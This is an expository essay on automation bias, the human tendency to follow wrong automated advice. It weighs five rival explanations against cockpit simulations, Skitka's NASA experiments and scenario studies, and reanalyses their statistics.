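# Why people follow automated advice when it is wrong: experiments that test the rival explanations

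## The five explanations and what each one predicts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking other available evidence. An aid is anything that gives a person advice or warnings but leaves the decision to them, such as a flight computer, a spell-checker, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or a language model that answers questions. Psychologists named the tendency in the 1990s, in studies of pilots, and still disagree about what causes it.

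An accident from the same period shows what this can look like. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, in Colombia. The crew wanted to steer to a radio beacon near the city, so they typed part of its code into the navigation computer. The computer listed a beacon at Bogotá, which had a very similar code, above the one they wanted, and the crew chose the top entry. The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain.

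*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with this crash, which five explanations could fit. Checking the entry against a chart may have seemed more trouble than it was worth. The crew may have been too busy to notice where the aircraft was heading. They may have assumed that the computer knew its beacons, started from the top entry and seen no reason to change it, or felt that navigation was the computer's job by then. A single accident can't show which of these is right, but experiments sometimes can, because an experimenter can change one thing, such as how long a check takes or who the advice seems to come from, and count how often people still follow wrong advice.

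### The errors and their names

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer leaves a typo in because no red line appeared under it. Contradicting evidence remains part of the definition for newer systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people who favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

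Two other common terms are overreliance, which means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it, and complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Many researchers do not distinguish these from each other or from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, notes that researchers disagree about whether complacency is a separate phenomenon, and uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

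Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the terms "complacency" and "over-reliance" because using them means naming a cause, and blaming the operator for it, before anyone has found out what the cause was. They found that software that prompts radiologists to look at suspicious areas on mammograms made some readers worse on some cases, and that this could happen even to readers who said they mistrusted it. It would be strange to describe those readers' errors as the result of excessive trust.

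### The five accounts

In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka offered three reasons why people might rely on automation when they shouldn't, and Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework on them. The effort account is the one Mosier and Skitka called the cognitive miser hypothesis. It holds that people accept advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. The aid's answer is already there, so it becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Someone may adopt the answer at once, or may only search less than they otherwise would. In a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. On this account, reliance should depend most on how much time and thought it takes to find out whether the advice is right. Alberdi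 and colleagues cite an argument by Wickens and Dixon that operators under heavy workload may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to keep their capacity for other tasks.

The attention account holds that people either fail to look at the evidence that contradicts the aid or look at it without taking it in. In discounting, by contrast, a person notices the evidence but gives it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) made the main case for the attention account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, arguing that automation bias and complacency overlap and that attention is central to both. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias in either novices or experts. If that is right, it fits better with a limit on attention than with a reluctance to work.

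Mosier and Skitka's authority hypothesis holds that people give extra weight to machines' advice because they think machines are more competent or objective. Dzindolet and colleagues found some direct evidence of this belief. They showed students about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and asked them to spot camouflaged soldiers. Some students expected help from a computer routine and others from the previous participant's answers, and the instructions warned both groups that the helper was imperfect. Beforehand, the students predicted about 14 errors from the computer and about 46 from the person. Dzindolet and colleagues then amended the hypothesis, proposing that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. Since people tend to overrate themselves, this comparison can also lead to disuse, the neglect of an aid that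 would have helped. The amended version is more realistic than simple deference but harder to refute, because almost any level of reliance fits some pair of beliefs about the aid and oneself unless the experimenter has measured both.

The idea of anchoring came to automation research from the general psychology of judgement. A person who sees a number before making an estimate tends to start from that number and adjust too little, even when the number is arbitrary. When an automated aid is on the screen, its answer becomes the starting point. Gadala's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias* (2017), treated anchoring under a separate heading from rules of thumb, complacency and attention. There is good reason to do so, because a person could read every gauge, trust the computer no more than they would a stranger, and still end up too close to its answer.

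In the responsibility account, also from Mosier and Skitka, people do less because they feel that the aid shares or carries responsibility for the outcome. The account is based on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A person teamed with a computer might slacken in the same way. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this with Shepperd's theory that effort depends on whether people think their own contribution is needed, whether they think the team's success will change the outcome, and whether the outcome is worth the effort.

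They also note that loafing is harder to explain with one person and one machine. People loaf in groups partly because nobody can tell who did what, and here that is usually easy to tell. People may still loaf because they feel dispensable, and that feeling grows as the aid seems better than they are. The authority explanation depends on the same belief that the aid is better, so the two explanations overlap.

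### Which manipulations can separate them

Each row of the table below is something an experimenter can change while keeping the advice equally wrong. Each cell gives the result to expect if a single explanation accounted for all of the behavior, which is probably never the case. A dagger marks a result that two or more explanations predict, so observing it cannot distinguish between them.

| What the experimenter does | Effort | Attention | Authority | Anchoring | Responsibility |
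|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes checking costlier | Errors rise † | Errors rise if the extra work competes for attention † | No change | Pull of the advice may grow, since adjusting takes work † | Errors rise if the cost lowers motivation † |
| Puts the contradicting evidence in plain view | Errors fall † | Errors fall, unless people look without seeing † | Errors persist, because people discount the evidence | Answers still lean towards the advice | Little change |
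| Changes the source label from person to machine | No change | No change | More errors † | No change | Possibly more errors † |
| Shows the advice after the person's own judgement instead of before | Errors fall, since the work is already done † | Errors fall, since people have already looked at the evidence † | Little change | Errors fall, since the person's own answer becomes the anchor † | Little change, or less work on the first answer |
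| Makes the person answerable | Errors fall, since a mistake now costs more † | Little change where attention is already full | No change, or more errors if following the machine is easier to defend | Little change | Errors fall † |

Accountability is the clearest example of two explanations predicting the same result. Suppose people follow wrong advice less often after an experimenter warns them that they will have to justify their decisions. The responsibility account predicts this because they can no longer shift responsibility for the outcome to the aid. The effort account also predicts it because a mistake now has worse consequences for them, which makes checking worth the effort. Separating the two would take a further condition that raises the stakes, for example by paying for accuracy, without changing whose decision it is.

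Making checking harder has a similar weakness as a test when it is done by adding other work. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people over-relied on an automated monitoring system only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand. Dzindolet and colleagues count the extra tasks as a cost, which they classify under motivation, the branch of their framework that grew out of the responsibility hypothesis. An attention theorist would say that the two tasks left people too little attention to monitor the system. A better experiment would make the check itself longer or harder and leave the other work unchanged, although a long check could also tire people's attention.

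Putting the evidence in plain view is a more informative test because it separates the explanations into two groups. Skitka distinguished discounting other evidence from what she called short-circuited analysis, which means acting before looking at anything else. If the errors vanish when the gauge reading is beside the advice, discounting was not the main cause, and authority and anchoring become less likely explanations. Effort and attention both remain possible. Recording where people looked can help separate these two, since someone who opened the evidence, spent time on it and still erred was not saving the effort of opening it.

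Varying the source label, the statement of who or what produced the advice, looks like the cleanest test of authority. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to use human and automated advice alike as a shortcut, so effort alone predicts that the label has no effect. But the label may change people's sense of duty as well as their opinion of the source's competence, and both changes would push them towards the machine. In one of the experiments, students could bet on their own answers or on their aid's, and then explained their choice. Among those with a human aid, 24 (44%) said they relied on themselves because they had a moral obligation to do so, compared with 9 (17%) of those with an automated aid.

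Changing when the advice appears does little to tell effort, attention and anchoring apart, because all three accounts predict that making people answer before they see the advice will help. An interface that does this is one form of cognitive forcing, a rule that makes people think before they can accept advice. Dzindolet and colleagues offer indirect evidence from the soldier photographs. When the computer's verdict came first, students relied on it too much. When it came only after their own answers, they then had to choose whose answers would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had just learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. This large difference shouldn't be credited entirely to the order, because answering about one slide and choosing whose answers to count over a whole run of slides are different decisions. A sharper test would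 use cases where the advice is right and the person's first answer is wrong. Anchoring predicts that people will stick to their own answer there too, while the effort account gives no particular reason to expect this.

### Measuring reliance

Counting how often people are wrong when the aid is wrong is the obvious measure, and on its own it is close to uninterpretable. In the soldier photographs with the computer's verdict first, the probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues read this as more misuse than disuse. But suppose that students working alone would have misjudged 20% of the slides. Then wrong advice cost them 7 points and right advice saved them 7. If they would have misjudged 30% alone, wrong advice did no harm at all. Only a group that does the same task without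 advice can settle which it was. (The slides also vanished after three-quarters of a second, so there was no evidence left to go back and check.)

Skitka's first experiment has such a baseline. Eighty students flew a simplified simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events but missed six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of those six events, against 0.18 for students without it. (Her discussion gives 65% against 97% correct, which does not quite match the 2.44.) Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so the count of misses is conservative.

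Her design cannot provide the same baseline for commission errors, because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow. A no-advice group can provide a baseline when people could reach the same wrong answer on their own, as they can with a diagnosis or an estimate.

A difference from the baseline still does not prove overreliance, because a tool can cause errors even when users don't follow its advice. Alberdi and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Designers who want a tool to miss fewer targets usually have to accept more false prompts. Users spend time explaining each false prompt away, come under time pressure, and search the rest of the image less thoroughly. They can then miss targets even on cases where the tool's advice was correct. Averages can also hide added errors. Earlier studies had found the mammogram software helpful or ineffectual on average, while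 Alberdi and colleagues found fewer errors for some readers on some cases and more for others.

For numerical judgements there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. The person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the first answer is 40, the advice is 80 and the final answer is 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, which means the person moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer. The formula also requires a first answer, so it can measure reliance only when people answer before seeing the advice, which several of the explanations predict will reduce reliance.

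The best weight depends on how accurate the aid is relative to the person. If their errors are independent and average zero, with variance s² for the person and t² for the aid, then a final answer that gives the aid weight w has an error variance of (1 − w)²s² + w²t². This is smallest when w = s² / (s² + t²). If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the aid's, s² is four times t², and the best weight is 0.8. The person in the example, who gave the advice a weight of 0.5, would then be using it too little.

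The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no advice, so following an aid that is usually right is not in itself a bias. If an aid is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time and cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong, following the aid every time gives 90% correct. Overriding it at every disagreement would bring the person back down to 70%. But a person who always follows the aid also accepts all its wrong answers, and would score zero if an experimenter looked only at those cases. Judging complacency also requires a standard for how often a person should check a system that fails, for example, six times in 100.

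An experimenter who calls the behaviour a bias therefore has to show that people could have got better evidence with a reasonable amount of effort. Skitka's experiment comes close to showing this. The gauges and map were always accurate, she had told the students so, and both were on the same screen as the aid. The students also underestimated the aid, judging on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Yet when its instructions contradicted the instruments, which happened six times, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average.

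## Cockpit simulations that compare missed problems with wrong actions

The students in Skitka's first experiment made both omission and commission errors. Mosier and Skitka traced both to one habit, relying on the aid's prompts instead of looking for information themselves. If they are right, anything that weakens the habit should reduce both errors. A change that reduces only one would suggest that the errors have separate causes, or at least that the same cause produces them in different ways.

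In Skitka's simulator, catching an unannounced problem took more monitoring than catching a wrong instruction. Students steered with a joystick in one corner of the screen, and the other corners showed the aid's messages, four gauges and a map. They could catch a wrong instruction about a gauge by glancing at that gauge when the message appeared, but they had to keep scanning for the whole flight to catch unannounced problems, because a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. A student who checked every instruction but never scanned would make no commission errors and many omission errors.

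### The engine-fire checklist

The earliest of these cockpit experiments tested only wrong actions. In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), crews performed a simulated engine shutdown with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

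The group that used a paper checklist provides a baseline for commission errors, which Skitka's design could not. A quarter of those pilots shut down the wrong engine, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points in the automated group's error rate.

How much the 50-point gap can be trusted depends on the number of crews. Jovchevski and colleagues don't give that number, and neither does Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which quotes the same percentages. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time with four crews in each group, and about 4% of the time with twelve.

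Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that both memorised steps and a checklist that displays the state of the system discourage crews from gathering information. The authority account doesn't easily explain the memory result, since a crew working from memory has no machine to defer to. Effort and attention fit the findings better, because crews have less reason to look at the engine instruments when they already remember the next step or can read it on a screen.

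### What the aid changed in the students' monitoring

Skitka's NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, which does not fit their mean of 2.44 misses. Aviation Today's account of the journal version, which Skitka published with Mosier and Burdick in November 1999, gives 41% as the rate of missed events and 65% as the rate at which students followed wrong instructions. Those rates match means of 2.44 and 3.92 out of six. The NASA report probably has the commission error rate where the accuracy figure should be.

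The totals in the report support this. On average, aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events that the aid handled properly, noticed 3.56 unannounced events and resisted 2.08 wrong instructions. These add up to 88.67, the overall score that Skitka reports.

She observes that this score is almost the same as the aid's own accuracy of 88%. But the students don't seem to have simply followed the aid, because they lost about five points on events where it was right and gained more than five where it was wrong.

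The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on the 88 events the aid handled well, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, an aid that failed on one event in five would have done as much harm as good. But people might not rely on a worse aid as heavily.

There was no sign that students saved effort by following the aid. The two groups steered about equally well and reported equal difficulty and effort. This counts against the idea that people spend the saved effort on their other tasks, but it is weak evidence on whether they saved any. The effort questions asked whether students had tried to steer better and respond faster on every trial, and a student who never checked the aid's instructions could truthfully agree.

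Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, while 23% followed every one. To find out why students differed, Skitka correlated their errors with their questionnaire answers. Students who agreed that the aid had helped them respond accurately made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. Students who agreed that it had let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map also made more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

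The data can't establish that responsibility (the second pair) explains more than authority (the first), though it comes out slightly ahead. With about 39 students, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.44 to 0.81, and one of 0.59 with a true value from 0.34 to 0.76. Students also answered after the flights, so those who had followed the aid all session may have concluded from their own behaviour that they had handed the job over. Agreeing that the aid helped is also partly accurate, because it did raise accuracy on most events, presumably most for the students who used it most. Students were not asked where they had been looking, so attention could not have ranked first, whatever its real importance.

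Skitka's table and text are inconsistent on two further correlations. In the table, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid failed made fewer errors. That would mean that people who thought the aid less reliable were more careful, as one would expect. In the text, Skitka concludes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". If the table's labels are right, the contradiction disappears.

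Both errors at least went with the same attitudes, which is what a shared cause predicts. The second experiment is where they came apart.

### Training, a prompt and a second person

Skitka recruited 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Skitka also varied the training. The results for commission errors were as follows.

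| Training | What the students learned | Mean commission errors out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | They can check instructions against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must verify | They must check every instruction | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Bias training | They must check every instruction; people with aids tend to make omission and commission errors, and there are ways to avoid both | 2.59 | 1.72 |

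Training changed the number of commission errors, but the word "Verify" and a second person did not. None of the three had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusions when they published the experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

The training effect is probably real but weaker than the NASA report suggests. Skitka gives an F (the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them) of 12.80, but the means and standard deviations in the table, with 32 crews in each group, give only about 3.8. The numerator of that ratio is 12.6, so the reported F may be a copying error. An F of 3.8 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the gap between standard and bias training holds up. The gap between bias training and a plain order to verify is only about 1.6 standard errors,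 which is weak evidence, although Skitka reports it as significant. It is therefore unclear whether teaching crews about the bias helped more than simply ordering them to check.

Bias training produced a worthwhile reduction of a third in how often students followed wrong instructions, but they still followed them 2.59 times out of six on average. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate.

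The "Verify" prompt may have failed because it came with every instruction, right or wrong, and so gave no hint about which to doubt. It also appeared with the aid's messages rather than beside the gauges. It may have been too weak a change to test any of the five explanations.

Pairs might notice more than one person would, or each member might pay less attention because the other was there. Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and solo students, so a rough estimate has to use the overall rate of 31% of unannounced events missed. If each member of a pair missed events at that rate and they watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A difference that large should have been visible with 96 crews, so the null result means the pairs were not working as two independent monitors. A smaller gain, such as half an error per crew, could easily have gone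 undetected.

It is hard to say from this design why they weren't, because two explanations predict the same result. The co-pilot had to do 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, which drained attention. The co-pilot also had no buttons to press, since the pilot made all the responses, and may have felt dispensable and loafed. A parallel NASA simulation that used pilots in pairs also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot helps.

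### Professional pilots

Students who have just learned a simulator might follow an aid because they doubt their own ability. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested whether experts do the same by having pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, fly scenarios where they could make either kind of error.

Aviation Today describes what were probably the same flights, from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system falsely announced a fire, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in the questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

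The pilots knew the rule and broke it, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. This also suggests a limit to what Skitka's bias training could achieve outside her simulator, since the pilots already had the relevant knowledge. But the scenario does not show why they broke the rule. A fire warning is more urgent than a gauge reset, and a pilot who feels there is no time to check may act on the alert without strongly believing it. Years of flying with alerts that were nearly always right would also make pilots more likely to act without checking.

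Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. After a false fire warning, for example, a pilot might recall another sign of fire. This is hard to reconcile with discounting, because someone who had noticed the contradiction and overruled it would be expected to remember it. Expectation could have filled in the missing cue at the time, which would be a failure of attention. The pilot could equally have supplied the cue afterwards to make sense of having shut down an engine. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about evidence from people's own reports, including the correlations from Skitka's first experiment.

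Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. On reanalysis, they found that pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That is weak support for the responsibility account, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The null result is not strong evidence against it either, because professional pilots already answer for their flying and the experimenters may have had little to add. In other flight simulations, people made fewer errors when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy, according to *Check the box!*, an article on hiring software.

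Experience did not protect the pilots, and it seems to have made them more likely to miss problems. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This fits poorly with the idea that people wait for the aid because they doubt themselves. It fits better with a habit formed over years in which no alert did mean that nothing was wrong. But experience can't be randomly assigned, and experienced pilots also differ from newer ones in age and training, so experience itself may not explain the difference.

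### How much weight the difference can bear

The case for two separate causes rests mostly on Skitka's second experiment, where bias training reduced wrong actions but had no significant effect on missed problems. To support that case, Skitka would need to test whether training changed wrong actions more than missed problems, and no such test is reported. A significant effect on one error and a non-significant effect on the other do not establish a significant difference between the two effects.

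Omissions were also the rarer error, and about half of the participants made none, so there was less to reduce. If training had cut omissions by a third, as it did commissions, an experiment of this size would have detected the drop only about one time in three. The result is therefore quite likely even if both errors share a single cause, and it isn't clear evidence that their causes differ.

Even if the difference is real, effort or attention alone could explain it. Bias training gave students a specific thing to do whenever the aid issued an instruction, which was to check the relevant gauge. To prevent omissions, it could only tell them to keep watching without a prompt while they did a continuous steering task. If effort explains the difference, students made the easy check and skipped the harder monitoring. If attention explains it, the aid's instructions reminded students to look,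 and they had no such reminder when it was silent. The experiment does not favour either explanation.

The other three accounts explain these results less well. Anchoring needs an initial answer, and an aid's silence is at best a vague one ("nothing is wrong"), so anchoring was never a promising explanation of omissions. If deference to the machine or off-loaded responsibility caused both errors, then training that explained how people over-rely on aids, and how to watch for problems the aid does not announce, should have reduced both. Five minutes of practice may be too short to change such beliefs, but that would make it hard to explain why commission errors fell.

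A more basic objection is that each type of error can have several causes. Alberdi and colleagues argue that omissions with alerting systems come from several mechanisms and that training, the usual remedy, does not address all of them. Their mammogram readers could miss a tumour because false prompts had used up their time, not because they were waiting for a prompt.

Jovchevski and colleagues would divide the errors differently, much as Skitka separated short-circuited analysis from discounting. They call automation bias weak when people never consult the contradicting evidence and strong when they know of it and follow the aid anyway. Either kind can lead to a missed problem or a wrong action. A student who resets a normal gauge may never have looked at it, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. These two cases call for different remedies, but Skitka's count of button presses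 can't distinguish them.

Later work outside the cockpit has not reproduced the split between omission and commission errors, though it has not tested it in the same way. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) scored the two kinds of error separately when prescribing software gave incorrect support. Interruptions barely changed omission errors (0.1% more) and did not significantly change commission errors (9.7% fewer). More complex cases did not significantly change either (4.2% fewer omissions and 5.0% fewer commissions). Complexity did raise commission errors by 9.2% in the control scenarios, so the added complexity was enough to affect performance. The interruption result fits slightly poorly with the attention account, under which people should miss more problems after an interruption.

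In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, participants screened simulated baggage alone or with an aid that tended either to miss targets, which invites omission errors, or to raise false alarms, which invites commission errors. People reported targets faster with the aid that tended to miss them, but overall the two faults did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy. The experiment varied the aid and not the person's training, so it doesn't contradict Skitka's result, but it also doesn't support the idea that missed problems and wrong actions always have different causes.

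## Scenario studies that show the aid and the instruments side by side

The students who followed wrong instructions in the simulator might never have looked at the gauges, or they might have looked and discounted them. To find out which, Skitka ran three further studies in which each student read about an emergency where a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The text stated what each recommended and how often each was right, and students had to answer a question confirming that they understood the recommendations before choosing between them.

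If students still favoured the computer when the gauges were more reliable, they would be discounting the gauges, because they knew what the gauges showed. If they did not favour the computer, the commission errors in the simulator more probably came from a failure to check the gauges.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined that they were pilots who had just heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka based the story on the engine-fire checklist experiment of 1992. She combined three levels of computer reliability with three levels of gauge reliability and set each combination both near an airport and far from one, so each student made 18 choices. Choices that followed the computer scored +1 and those that followed the gauges scored −1,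 so a student who always followed the computer would average +1.

The other two scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, used the same scoring. In the table, a mean of zero corresponds to following the computer in half of the choices. The last column shows each mean as the share of choices that followed the computer, with a 95% range calculated from the spread of the students' averages.

| Scenario | Students | Mean choice | Standard deviation | Choices that followed the computer |
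|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 50.5% (46–55%) |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 49.5% (43–56%) |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 52% (44–60%) |

Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauge readings once they have them, and that the students in her simulator had failed to check the gauges. The ranges are narrow enough to rule out a strong average preference for the computer, but not a preference of a few percentage points.

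### One choice worked through

Suppose the computer is right 50% of the time, the gauges are right 80% of the time, and the nearest airport is far away. The computer indicates that engine 1 is damaged, the gauges indicate engine 2, and one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the computer is right is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the chance that only the gauges are right is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The gauges are therefore four times as likely to be right, so a careful student turns off engine 2. Turning off engine 1 would suggest carelessness or a preference for the computer.

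By the same calculation, the best strategy is always to follow the source with the higher reliability percentage. Most students did this in the aeroplane scenario, whichever source that was and however far away the airport was.

Skitka gives the highest level of reliability as 90% in some places and 99% in others, and the difference affects how hard some of the choices were. When a source that is right 80% of the time disagrees with one that is right 90% of the time, the better source is correct in about 69% of cases. If the better source is right 99% of the time, it is correct in about 96% of them, and hardly anyone should get the choice wrong. The sample question in the nuclear scenario uses 90%, so students probably saw that figure.

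She also writes that students in the nuclear scenario made 18 choices, but two levels each of computer reliability, gauge reliability and risk give only eight combinations. The variances she reports also fit eight.

### Two groups with opposite leanings

An average of zero could hide a serious bias if half of the students blindly followed the computer and the other half blindly followed the gauges. Something like this seems to have happened in the aeroplane scenario, where students' averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, with few near zero. Skitka took this as a sign that people differ in how much attention they pay to automated and traditional sources.

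A more innocent explanation is that students broke ties differently. In six of the 18 choices, the computer and the gauges were equally reliable. A student who followed the better source in the other 12 would average zero on those, because the computer was better in six and the gauges in six. Always siding with the computer in the ties would then bring the overall average to 6/18, or +0.33, and always siding with the gauges would bring it to −0.33. If half the students had done each, the standard deviation would have been about 0.33, and Skitka reports 0.35.

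So the two groups probably reasoned in the same way and differed only in how they chose when neither answer was better. Other patterns of choice can also produce an average of 0.33, but this explanation fits Skitka's finding that choices did not lean significantly either way when the sources were equally reliable.

Skitka used questionnaires to test whether a preference for the computer went with any of five broad personality traits or five aspects of the need for a definite answer. Each scenario produced one significant correlation, of 0.26 or 0.27. The trait was closed-mindedness in the aeroplane scenario, discomfort with ambiguity in the car and a preference for order in the nuclear plant. With ten independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one such result in a given scenario about 40% of the time. All three traits are aspects of the need for a definite answer, which is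 mildly suggestive, but Skitka was right not to make much of the correlations.

### A preference for doing something

In the simulator, the aid always told students to press a button, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing. Students who pressed a button whenever they were in doubt would have made many commission errors even if they did not trust the aid. Both sources in the aeroplane scenario recommended shutting down an engine, so it could not test this explanation, and Skitka designed the other two scenarios to do so.

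In the car scenario, some students read that the on-board computer had detected a loss of oil pressure and recommended stopping immediately, while the gauges looked normal. The others read that the gauges showed the fault and the computer found nothing wrong. In the nuclear scenario, the two sources conflicted in the same way over whether the reactor was overheating and needed an emergency shutdown.

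Students tended to follow whichever source called for action. This was clear in the nuclear scenario, where the mean choice was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, meaning that students shut the reactor down in just over two-thirds of their choices in both versions. The two scores nearly cancel out, so the overall mean of 0.04 does not show the pattern.

The overall mean for the car scenario needs a small correction. Skitka writes that half of the students had the version in which the computer called for stopping. But the averages she gives for what must be that version are all exact multiples of 1/47, so it probably had 47 of the 69 students. Since students leaned towards the source that called for action, this uneven split pushed the overall mean towards the computer. Weighting the two versions equally moves the mean from −0.01 to about −0.09, a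 slight lean towards the gauges that could easily be chance.

The strength of the preference depended on the risk. Students were inclined to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but showed no preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky. In the nuclear scenario, they were much more inclined to shut down the reactor when overheating could release radioactivity. Skitka calls this an action bias and points out that some students acted even when the source recommending action was the less reliable one.

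"Bias" may be too strong a word, because a sensible person would consider more than reliability. Suppose a computer that is right half the time reports an oil failure, and gauges that are right 80% of the time show no fault. If a fault and no fault were equally likely to begin with, there is still a 20% chance of a fault. Stopping is then the better choice if a ruined engine is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which it surely is for most drivers in a safe area. Real faults are rarer than this example assumes, which would weaken the case for stopping. The students responded to risk roughly as people would if they weighed how bad each mistake would be.

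Students may also have anchored on the first thing they read, because in both scenarios the source that called for action came before the one that found nothing wrong. This is unlikely to explain much, since the computer came first in the aeroplane scenario and gained no advantage there.

The preference for action is still a serious rival explanation for some of the earlier errors. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning were also following the source that told them to act. But this preference can't explain every commission error, because some of the simulator's wrong instructions told students to press one button when the gauges called for another. Skitka does not say how often students followed these instructions compared with instructions to act when nothing was needed, which would have shown how much of the 65% error rate came from the preference for action. She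 recommended repeating the test in a simulator.

### What stating the reliability leaves out

The best argument for Skitka's conclusion is the contrast between her two kinds of study. Students in the simulator knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who read both recommendations on the page mostly went with the more reliable source. Something about having to find the evidence seems to have made the simulator students more likely to follow the aid.

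But the two situations differed in other ways too. Nobody in the scenarios had to steer with a joystick or respond within ten seconds. Students would also have realized what the exercise was about when they saw the percentages change from one choice to the next, and comparing two percentages is easy. People who would compare them correctly on paper might not do so in a cockpit, as with the professional pilots who shut down an engine against their own rule.

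Real operators sometimes follow a system they have reason to doubt. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. This looks more like discounting contrary evidence than failing to look at it. A preference for action may also have played a part, as in the nuclear scenario, because holding fire could have been fatal if the threat had been real.

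A more basic problem is that stating the computer's reliability removes the inflated belief in machines that the authority account depends on. A student who has just read that the computer is right 50% of the time will not overrate it. Skitka therefore tested whether people favour a computer they know is no better than the gauges, and on average they don't. She did not test whether people who have to judge a computer's reliability for themselves overrate it and so give its advice too much weight. The gauges were also machines, so a general respect for machines would have favoured both the gauges and the computer.

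The aeroplane scenario is stronger evidence against anchoring than against authority, since students read the computer's answer first and did not lean towards it. Effort and attention both remain possible explanations, because reading two sentences is easy and nothing competed for the students' attention. Skitka ruled out discounting and inferred from this that people had failed to check, without observing anyone checking. That inference leaves out people who look at a gauge without taking in what it says, and finding them requires a record of what each person opened or looked at.

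### Later studies with the evidence in view

More than ten years later, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field and still found little to show whether commission errors come from giving the evidence too little weight or from neglecting it. Later work has not settled the question in Skitka's favour.

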